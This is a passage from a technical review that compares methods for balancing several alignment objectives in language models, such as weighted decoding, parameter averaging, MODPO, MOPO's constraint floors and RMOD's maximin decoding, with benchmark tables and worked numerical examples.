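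Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, ran the older methods on Llama-2-7B with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each weighting of the rewards, their own method fine-tunes a model on about a hundred example answers that suit the weighting, then on 50 more that the fine-tuned models generated. Rewards-in-Context trains one model that takes the desired rewards in its prompt. *Hypervolume* is the area the achieved front covers, so higher is better. The *collapse rate* is the share of responses that repeat a phrase more than three times or have fewer than five words.

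| Method | Weightings | GPU-hours for training | Hypervolume | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 5 | 2,273 | 0.378 | 35% |
| Parameter averaging | 11 | 924 | 0.361 | 31% |
| MOD | 11 | 924 | 0.355 | 50% |
| MODPO | 5 | 514 | 0.507 | 14% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 132 | 0.633 | 42% |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 56 | 0.753 | 7% |

Averaging parameters did slightly better than MOD, the reverse of Shi and colleagues' result, and both were close to MORLHF. These three methods differed much less from one another than from MODPO and the methods that fine-tune on existing data.

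The collapse rates suggest that poor PPO training held back all three. MORLHF doesn't combine any models, yet 35% of its responses collapsed, compared with only 19% for Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning. MOD's higher rate may come partly from always taking the top token, which tends to produce repetition.

Gu and colleagues' ablation suggests that using a small, selective dataset mattered far more to the collapse than how the examples were scored. When they used weighted reward to choose as few examples as the first stage of their method uses, 6.7% of responses collapsed, compared with 6.1% for that stage. When they fine-tuned on a larger set, also ranked by weighted reward, 36% collapsed. These results give little support to their explanation, which is that adding up weighted rewards causes the collapse by teaching the model conflicting patterns.

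*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) reports a method that beats both MOD and averaging at every weighting in seven two-objective tests. The paper treats MORLHF as the theoretical upper bound, and its method comes close to MORLHF's results. MORLHF is the upper bound for exact training and the regularised objective, but a real PPO run can fall well below that bound, as the Reddit summaries show. Developers can also retrain without PPO. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) uses one reward model to score several qualities, adds up the scores, and trains on the total with GRPO.

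### Swiss-Knife

In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) compared decoding methods on the newer Qwen2.5-7B. They used DPO to train three adapters, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In their own method, a smaller model proposes seven ways to continue the response, the adapters score each one, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons helps to pick one. A larger Qwen model judged the finished responses for quality, safety and honesty. The main score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is low if any one is low.

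MOD's average score was only 0.474, compared with 0.708 for parameter averaging, 0.750 for the model without adapters and 0.797 for Swiss-Knife. MOD refused 67% of the prompts, while the model without adapters refused 30%.

This is probably weaker evidence for averaging over MOD than it looks, because the results for individual weightings suggest a different explanation. The next table separates the three weightings that put all the weight on one objective from the four that mix objectives.

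| Method | Mean score, one objective only | Mean score, mixed weightings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.650 | 0.742 |
| MOD | 0.475 | 0.474 |
| Swiss-Knife | 0.788 | 0.804 |

When one objective has all the weight, averaging and MOD should both run that objective's specialised model and score about the same. But averaging scores 0.175 higher, so the two baselines must have differed in something other than the combining method, such as the adapters, the decoding settings or the code. That difference probably explains much of the gap at mixed weightings too, so the test is weak evidence about whether averaging or MOD combines models better.

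Similarly, Karmakar and colleagues criticise averaging for a score of 0.543 that came from the harmlessness adapter alone, with all the weight on harmlessness. With equal weights, the averaged model scored 0.763, slightly above the plain model's 0.753.

Their most useful finding for MOD is that the adapters' implied rewards differ in scale. Within a set of candidates, the rewards implied by the harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty adapters varied in a ratio of about 6.4 to 4.5 to 1, so with nominally equal weights the honesty adapter had only about 9% of the influence. Removing the step that puts the adapters' scores on a common scale lowered Swiss-Knife's score from 0.741 to 0.524 on the half of the prompts used for this test. MOD adds the models' log-probabilities without rescaling, so it has the same problem if the user expects equal weights to give equal influence.

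Even with rescaling, changing Swiss-Knife's weights had little effect. The rank correlation between the weight on an objective and that objective's score was 0.21, which was not statistically significant with only seven weightings. The plain model doesn't use the weights, yet its score varied by 0.030 between weightings, slightly more than Swiss-Knife's did. Swiss-Knife's high scores are therefore not evidence that it gives different users different trade-offs.

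### Rewards that a program can check

Shen and colleagues compared parameter averaging and MODPO with their own network, which has several output heads and here uses equal weights. Of their objectives, a program can check maths accuracy, while engagement, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness need a judge or a learned reward model. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for maths and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness.

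| Method | Maths: accuracy | Maths: engagement | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.711 | 0.501 | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| DPO on pooled comparisons | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| Parameter averaging | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 |
| MODPO | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| Several heads | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

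MODPO did slightly better than averaging on all five measures, which again favours retraining. The network with several heads did best on the four subjective qualities, but most of that lead seems to come from training the heads together, because the accuracy head alone already scores 0.867 for engagement. The result therefore doesn't show that combining the outputs of independently trained models is better than averaging their parameters.

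When Shen and colleagues kept only the training comparisons on which helpfulness and honesty disagreed, ordinary DPO on the pooled comparisons reduced helpfulness to 0.340 and honesty to 0.073, both far below their values before training. Averaging gave scores of 0.607 and 0.350, and MODPO gave 0.613 and 0.339. Keeping the conflicting objectives apart during training mattered far more here than choosing between averaging and MODPO.

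None of the methods in the table improved maths accuracy much. Searching during generation, with a separate model scoring five possible next steps at a time and keeping the best, raised accuracy from 0.685 to 0.799 without further training of the language model, though engagement fell from 0.513 to 0.455. For an objective that a program can check, developers may gain more from a good scorer during generation than from any way of combining policies.

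### What each method costs

| Method | Training runs | Models run per token | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (MORLHF, MODPO) | One per weighting | One | The weighting must be known before training |
| Parameter averaging | One per objective | One | Same architecture and starting model |
| MOD | One per objective | One per objective | Same tokeniser |

How much training MOD and averaging save depends on the retraining method they replace. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, a MORLHF run for one weighting took about 455 GPU-hours, and training two specialised models with PPO took 924 in total. Training the specialised models therefore takes less compute than MORLHF once a developer needs three weightings. A MODPO run took about 103 GPU-hours, so MODPO uses less compute than training the specialised models for up to eight weightings.

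This second comparison is unfair to MOD and averaging, because DPO can train specialised models too. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a DPO or MODPO run used two GPUs for three hours, so two specialised models would take 12 GPU-hours and eleven MODPO models would take 66.

MOD's flexibility slows generation. With three adapters, MOD generated 8.1 tokens per second in Karmakar and colleagues' tests, about a third of the plain model's 24.5. Swiss-Knife generated 2.1. An averaged or retrained model runs at full speed. Shen and colleagues' shared network comes close, but the developer has to train all its heads together.

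Parameter averaging produces a different model for each weighting, so a server with many users has to store or rebuild a separate set of parameters for each weighting, and it can't easily process users with different weightings together. MOD runs the same specialised models for everyone and changes only the weights in the final sum. It can also handle negative weights on a safety objective, whereas averaging soon stopped producing meaningful text with them.

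For a weighting that many people use, retraining eventually takes less compute than MOD. Suppose there are three objectives, and generating all the responses for one weighting with a single model takes G GPU-hours. MOD takes about 3G, so a retrained model saves about 2G. A PPO run takes 54 GPU-hours, so retraining with PPO reduces total compute once G exceeds about 27. With MODPO, which takes 6 GPU-hours, the threshold is about 3. If an averaged model is good enough for that weighting, the developer saves the same 2G without another training run.

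## What if the goal is not a weighted sum?

All the methods so far need somebody to supply a weighting. A developer may find it easier to ask for the most helpful model that stays above some level of safety. If nobody knows the user's weighting, the developer may want to improve whichever objective scores worst. Under a KL penalty, both goals still reduce to maximizing a weighted sum. The main difference from ordinary weighting is how the weights are chosen.

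### What weighted sums can reach

The average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the penalty is convex, so each regularised objective is concave. If we mix two policies, the mixture's score on each objective is at least the same weighted average of their scores. The region on and below the Pareto front is therefore convex. At any point on the front, we can draw a straight line (or a plane, with more objectives) that touches the region without cutting through it, and its slope gives weights for which that point is best. So every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) applies the same result to KL-regularised decisions made in sequence.

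The argument fails if some distributions over responses are unavailable. Suppose a decoder always gives the same response to a prompt, and response B in the headache example scores 1.4 on both objectives instead of 2. Response A still scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and C scores the reverse. Neither A nor C beats B on both objectives, but no weighting selects B, because A or C always has a weighted reward of at least 1.5. A policy that gave A and C half the time each would average 1.5 on both objectives. But half of its answers would score 0 for harmlessness, so a user who cares about each answer may still prefer B.

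*Tchebycheff scalarisation* can find B because it picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score is smallest. If the ideal is 3 on both objectives and the weights are equal, B falls short by 1.6 on each, while A and C each fall short by 3 on one. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this rule to tune the software around AI agents, but the objectives rarely conflicted in its benchmarks. On one benchmark, a single candidate was best on both objectives. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the rule found more of the front than linear weights did in small discrete environments, but 11 weightings still didn't find all of it.

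Training can also fail to reach a policy that the weighted sum would select. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) cites evidence that optimisers minimising a sum of losses can stall far from the front, even if one solution would be best for every objective. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, warn that weighted losses can miss updates that would improve all the objectives at once. They adjust conflicting gradients instead, and report better trade-offs than earlier methods on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. A better training algorithm could fix these optimisation failures without changing the goal.

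Choosing the weights is harder, because equal changes in weight can have very unequal effects, as Kim and colleagues found. With β = 0.1, the best policy in the mortgage example gives the full page 3% of the time when thoroughness has a weight of 0.5, 20% at 0.6, 67% at 0.7 and 94% at 0.8, and the rate hardly changes after that. Jiang and colleagues' method trains models at a few weightings, measures how far apart their scores are, and then adjusts the weights to even out the gaps. This only helps users who can compare finished models before choosing a weighting.

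### Floors on the secondary objectives

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, question what a weighting such as 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety would even mean. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective and sets a floor for each of the others. It measures every objective by a win rate, the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a baseline policy. The problem is to maximise

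primary win rate − β KL(π‖π_ref), with the win rate on each secondary objective k at least b_k

A floor of 0.6 for harmlessness means the policy's responses must beat the baseline's on harmlessness at least 60% of the time. Most people would find this easier to interpret than a weight.

To solve the problem, we give each floor a Lagrange multiplier λ_k, which is never negative. Write p(y) for response y's win rate on the primary objective and q_k(y) for its win rate on secondary objective k. For given multipliers, the best policy is

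π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp( [p(y) + λ_1 q_1(y) + λ_2 q_2(y) + …] / β )

This is the optimum for a weighted sum in which the primary objective has weight 1 and the others have weights λ_k. If the policy would meet a floor even without that constraint, the floor's multiplier λ_k is zero. Otherwise, λ_k is just large enough for the policy to meet the floor exactly.

We can try this on the mortgage example with β = 1, using average rewards instead of win rates. The thoroughness model has an average brevity reward of 0.59, down from 1.155 under the reference. If we set the floor at 1.155, so that brevity can't get worse, the multiplier is about 0.9. The resulting policy gives the full page a probability of 0.28, the single sentence 0.23 and the short paragraph 0.49. A developer could get the same policy by weighting thoroughness at 0.53 and brevity at 0.47, with β = 0.53.

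Agnihotri and colleagues say that training on weighted rewards misses large parts of the front, and they support this with two toy problems in which a response is a number y between 0 and 1. In the first, the rewards are √y − y and −y², apart from terms that depend only on the prompt. The front runs from y = 0 to y = 0.25, and weighted sums reach all of it. For example, y = 0.16 is best when the first reward has a weight of 0.56. In the second problem, no weighting selects an intermediate y, but for any intermediate y, some random mixture of 0 and 1 does better on both rewards. The toy problems show the limits of using one weighting, or of always giving the same response, but not of weighted sums in general.

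### How MOPO works in practice

MOPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons and repeats four steps:

1. Make a cautious estimate of each secondary win rate.
2. Raise the multiplier of any objective below its floor, and lower the multipliers of those above.
3. Use the formula to compute how much likelier each response in the dataset should become.
4. Train the network to imitate those responses, giving more weight to those that should become likelier.

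The caution in the first step protects against errors from limited data. MOPO is meant to use the lowest win rate that any reweighting of the data within a set KL divergence can produce, but the published solution has a sign error and gives the highest. With a raw win rate of 0.5 and an allowed divergence of 0.1, the cautious estimate should be 0.28, but the printed formula gives 0.72.

The equations for the multipliers also leave out the condition that probabilities sum to one. Suppose one response has a win rate of 0.75 on the primary objective and 0.25 on the secondary, and another has the reverse. If the reference policy gives both equal probability, β = 0.1 and the secondary floor is 0.5, the printed equations give a secondary "win rate" of about 85, so the multiplier stays at zero. The actual policy's secondary win rate is 0.25. If the code follows the printed equations, it may not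 enforce the floors.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the solution is Pareto-optimal if the floors are high enough compared with the starting policy's scores, but their proof assumes that nothing on the front beats the starting policy on every objective, which is rarely true before training. A floor equal to the starting policy's own score is generally high enough, as 1.155 is in the mortgage example. Yet the policy for that floor averages 1.26 for thoroughness and 1.155 for brevity, and always giving the short paragraph would score higher on both, averaging 1.39. A simpler guarantee holds if we subtract the penalty from the primary score. The solution is then Pareto-optimal for any floors that some policy can meet, because only one policy maximises the resulting score within those floors.

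Some floors are impossible to meet. In the mortgage example, no policy can average 1.5 on both rewards, because the two rewards for any response add up to at most 2.77. With floors like these, the multipliers would grow without limit. A floor also applies only to an average, so a model could meet a floor for harmlessness by being very safe on most prompts and dangerous on a few.

In practice, MOPO avoids impossible floors by regularly resetting each one to a fraction of what a recent policy achieved. If that fraction were 0.9 and the policy only just met the floor each time, ten resets would lower the floor to 35% of its first value. A developer who needs a fixed safety standard therefore can't rely on these floors. MOPO also replaces the reference with a recent policy. With constant multipliers, ten rounds, each solved exactly, would give the same policy as one round with a tenth of the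 original β.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. These are the average normalised rewards on 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data:

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Hypervolume maximisation | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
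| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on pairs where the objectives agree | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

MOPO beats three of the four alternatives on every objective, but the fourth, Rewards-in-Context, is slightly more harmless. The results suggest that MOPO finds good compromises in a small model. The comparison doesn't test whether MOPO can keep an objective above a level chosen in advance.

### Protecting the worst-served objective

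A developer who knows neither the weights nor suitable floors can turn to maximin and maximise the lowest score. *MaxMin-RLHF*, the source of the impossibility result for pooled rewards, pursues this goal for groups of users during training. Son, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, pursue it for objectives during generation. Their method, RMOD, treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the weights:

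maximum over π of the minimum over w of [ w_1 V_1(π) + … + w_M V_M(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) ]

Here V_i(π) is the average reward for objective i. (Son and colleagues multiply the rewards by λ = 1/β instead of multiplying the penalty by β.) For any policy, the second player puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest average reward. The first player therefore maximises that lowest average minus the penalty.

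The bracketed expression is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so by the minimax theorem the two players can choose in either order without changing the result. If the weights are chosen first, the best policy is the usual optimum for a weighted reward, with value β log S_w. Minimising this value over the weights is a convex problem with one unknown per objective, so gradient descent can solve it.

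At the weights that minimize β log S_w, every objective with a positive weight has the same average reward. If two of them differed, moving weight to the one with the lower average reward would reduce β log S_w. Objectives with zero weight have an average reward at least as high as the others.

In the mortgage example with β = 1, log S_w is 1.466 when one objective has all the weight, 1.247 when the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and 1.169 when they are equal. The worst-case weights are therefore equal, and the resulting maximin policy gives each user a value of 1.169, so its value is the same for every weighting. This is only slightly above the reference policy's 1.155. The thoroughness model gives the two users 1.466 and 0.347.

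Maximin can also give up a lot on one objective for a tiny gain on another. If one policy scores 5 and 1 on two objectives and another scores 1.01 on both, maximin chooses the second.

### The RMOD decoder

RMOD doesn't combine specialised models. It needs the reference model and a *value function* for each objective, a small network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. The decoder then builds a response in blocks:

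1. Sample K possible next blocks of B tokens from the reference model.
2. Predict each objective's final reward for each block.
3. Start with equal weights and adjust them towards the worst case.
4. Add the block with the highest weighted prediction, and repeat.

The last step loses some of the protection. Suppose the three candidate blocks have predicted rewards of (3, 0), (1.4, 1.4) and (0, 3) and are equally likely. The worst-case weights are equal, so the decoder picks one of the lopsided blocks, whose weighted prediction is 1.5, over the even block, whose weighted prediction is 1.4. The exact solution would balance the two lopsided blocks by choosing between them at random. The decoder can only compensate later by giving the neglected objective more weight in the next block.

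The decoder also doesn't always reach the worst-case weights. Son and colleagues say that a strong penalty spreads the weights evenly and a weak one concentrates them on the worst objective, and their experiments show this pattern. The exact solution can do the opposite. If we subtract 1 from every brevity reward in the mortgage example, brevity gets all the weight at β = 10, because the policy can't move far enough from the reference to make up the difference, but only 0.66 at β = 0.1. The experiments probably show the reverse because a strong penalty makes each adjustment small, so the search ends while the weights are still close to equal.

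Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Gemma-2-2b-it, which has about 2 billion parameters. Their main measure is the *worst-case win rate*, the share of prompts for which the response's lowest reward is higher than that of the reference model's response. RMOD scored over 70% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and over 57% on UltraFeedback, a general set of instructions, with five objectives. The reported gains of up to 20% over other methods are in this win rate on the Anthropic prompts, not in overall response quality.

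RMOD also had a higher worst-case reward than parameter averaging and MOD, but those methods don't search among candidate blocks. The most informative comparison is with a decoder that uses the same search and value functions but keeps the weights equal. That decoder also beat averaging and MOD, so much of RMOD's lead over them may come from searching. RMOD did better than this decoder, with no significant increase in generation time. In one example from UltraFeedback, it made the response much more concise but slightly less truthful, honest and helpful.

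With up to ten objectives, RMOD kept a similar lead over equal weights, but the worst-case reward of both methods fell. Adding one particularly difficult objective caused a large drop.

### The problem of reward scales

To say which objective is worst, a developer has to compare rewards that may come from unrelated reward models. The next table shows how changes to the brevity reward affect three policies in the mortgage example with β = 1. Each cell gives the probabilities of the full page, the single sentence and the short paragraph. The floor is always the reference policy's average brevity reward.

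| Change to the brevity reward | Equal weights | Maximin | Floor on brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29, 0.29, 0.41 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.49 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.41 | 0.09, 0.58, 0.33 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.49 |
| Multiply by 10 | 0.00, 0.94, 0.06 | 0.62, 0.08, 0.31 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.49 |

Subtracting 1 from the brevity reward leaves the best policy for equal weights unchanged, but it makes brevity look like the worst-served objective, so maximin moves most of the way to the brevity model. Multiplying the reward by 10 makes the weighted sum favour brevity heavily, while maximin stops protecting brevity because its average now looks so high. The floor gives the same policy every time because it shifts and scales with the reward. MOPO's win rates have a similar advantage because they always range from 0 to 1.

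Son and colleagues standardise the UltraFeedback rewards, using their average and spread across the reference model's responses. This prevents an arbitrary choice of units from deciding the result, but equal standardised rewards can still differ in importance. If nearly all the reference responses are safe, dividing by the small spread in their safety scores makes trivial differences in safety look large. Weighted sums need a common scale too, as Karmakar and colleagues showed with their adapters.

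### Side-by-side tests

The closest 2026 comparison, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), covers related training methods but not MOPO or RMOD. It tests nine ways of combining objectives, including fixed linear weights, a Lagrangian method that adjusts weights to satisfy constraints, and a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarisation. Lu and Jiang trained models to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly.

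Changing the goal helped on only one of the two models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods improved all three objectives, while linear weights still reduced accuracy.

Lu and Jiang explain the losses with a formula for a small KL-regularised training step. To a first approximation, an objective's average reward changes in proportion to the covariance between its reward and the combined score. In the mortgage example, a first step with weights of 0.4 for thoroughness and 0.6 for brevity lowers the average thoroughness reward, because the covariance is −0.12. With equal weights, the covariance is 0.03, so thoroughness improves slightly. An objective that is easy to improve can dominate the combined score in the same way and lower the average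 reward for a harder one.

Giving more weight to the worst objective can also make training unstable. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried a smooth version of this idea in PPO and found that the estimates varied too much for clipping to control. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight only when the covariance falls below a target. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, COVER's final accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.358 for linear weights. On easier school maths problems, where the objectives already improved together, it finished at most 0.02 behind linear weights on any objective.
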